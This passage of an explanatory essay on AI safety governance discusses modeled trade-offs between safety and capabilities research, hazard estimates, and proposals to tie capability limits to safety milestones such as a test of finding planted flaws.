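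The company can therefore meet the deadline in principle. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34.4 months and miss the deadline. Productivity must be at least 57 percent of the assumed value, and the real minimum is higher because 57 percent leaves no compute for building the more capable model. The paper describes a workable plan that needs 69 percent. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops its models on the original schedule while continuing safety research with its larger supply of compute. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

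These results depend on the 8.3 percent figure, which nobody has measured. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's judgments that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would lower it to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a one-year pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to cause that drop. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), uses the same value. At that value, a year of safety research reduces later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

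The finding that capabilities research advances four times as fast therefore follows from the forecasters' opinions, and different opinions would change it. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the same limit would require only about 3.6 halvings, or 10.5 months of safety research at the same productivity.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges the missing measurement. Amodei has argued that safety researchers now get much more done because they can study and use better models, but the paper says this is "not a number a regulator can rely on".

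Such a number would be very hard to get. An irreversible catastrophe happens at most once, so researchers cannot count catastrophes before and after a new safety method. They would have to infer the hazard from smaller incidents or from tests, which may miss the failures that matter most. They would also need to know whether safety knowledge gained from today's models would still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the plan that starts with a year of safety research fails even at the assumed productivity.

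Whether slowing down helps can depend on the missing number. One rule in the paper cuts capabilities research to 7.7 percent of compute and stretches development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models.

### Capability limits tied to safety milestones

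Companies can tie a limit on capability to a condition on safety without converting one field's progress into the other's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up.

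Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that he proposed limits that could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

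Such a rule could use the planted-flaw test suggested above for scalable oversight. It might forbid companies from training a model with a loss below 0.70 until a team has found 95 of 100 flaws planted in an existing model's work. An inspector would only have to check whether the team has passed the test and whether the new model's loss would be below the limit. As with target dates, rescaling either measure would not change the result.

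But somebody still has to decide that finding 95 planted flaws is enough for a loss of 0.70. One expert might accept 80, while another might think that no result on planted flaws could justify the step. They disagree about how much alignment a given level of capability requires, which a shared unit was supposed to settle. The rule helps by narrowing this disagreement to a few specific decisions, since people can sometimes agree on a particular threshold without agreeing on a general theory.

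Whoever writes the rule must also choose measures that track what they care about. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected, and a team that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. If the limits are far apart, a dangerous ability could also appear between two of them.

Gan describes an accord that six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each company gains as much as before from moving faster. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests a simpler rule, under which a company would use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. A company would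 only need to track the date to follow this rule, but whether a month is long enough depends on how productive the safety research is.

A rule that makes capabilities research wait for safety research also doesn't specify how long the wait will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* simulates a similar rule, under which a company slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed a limit on hazard. In the simulations, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Companies and governments would have to decide in advance whether they would wait more than four years when a rival might catch up in one year.
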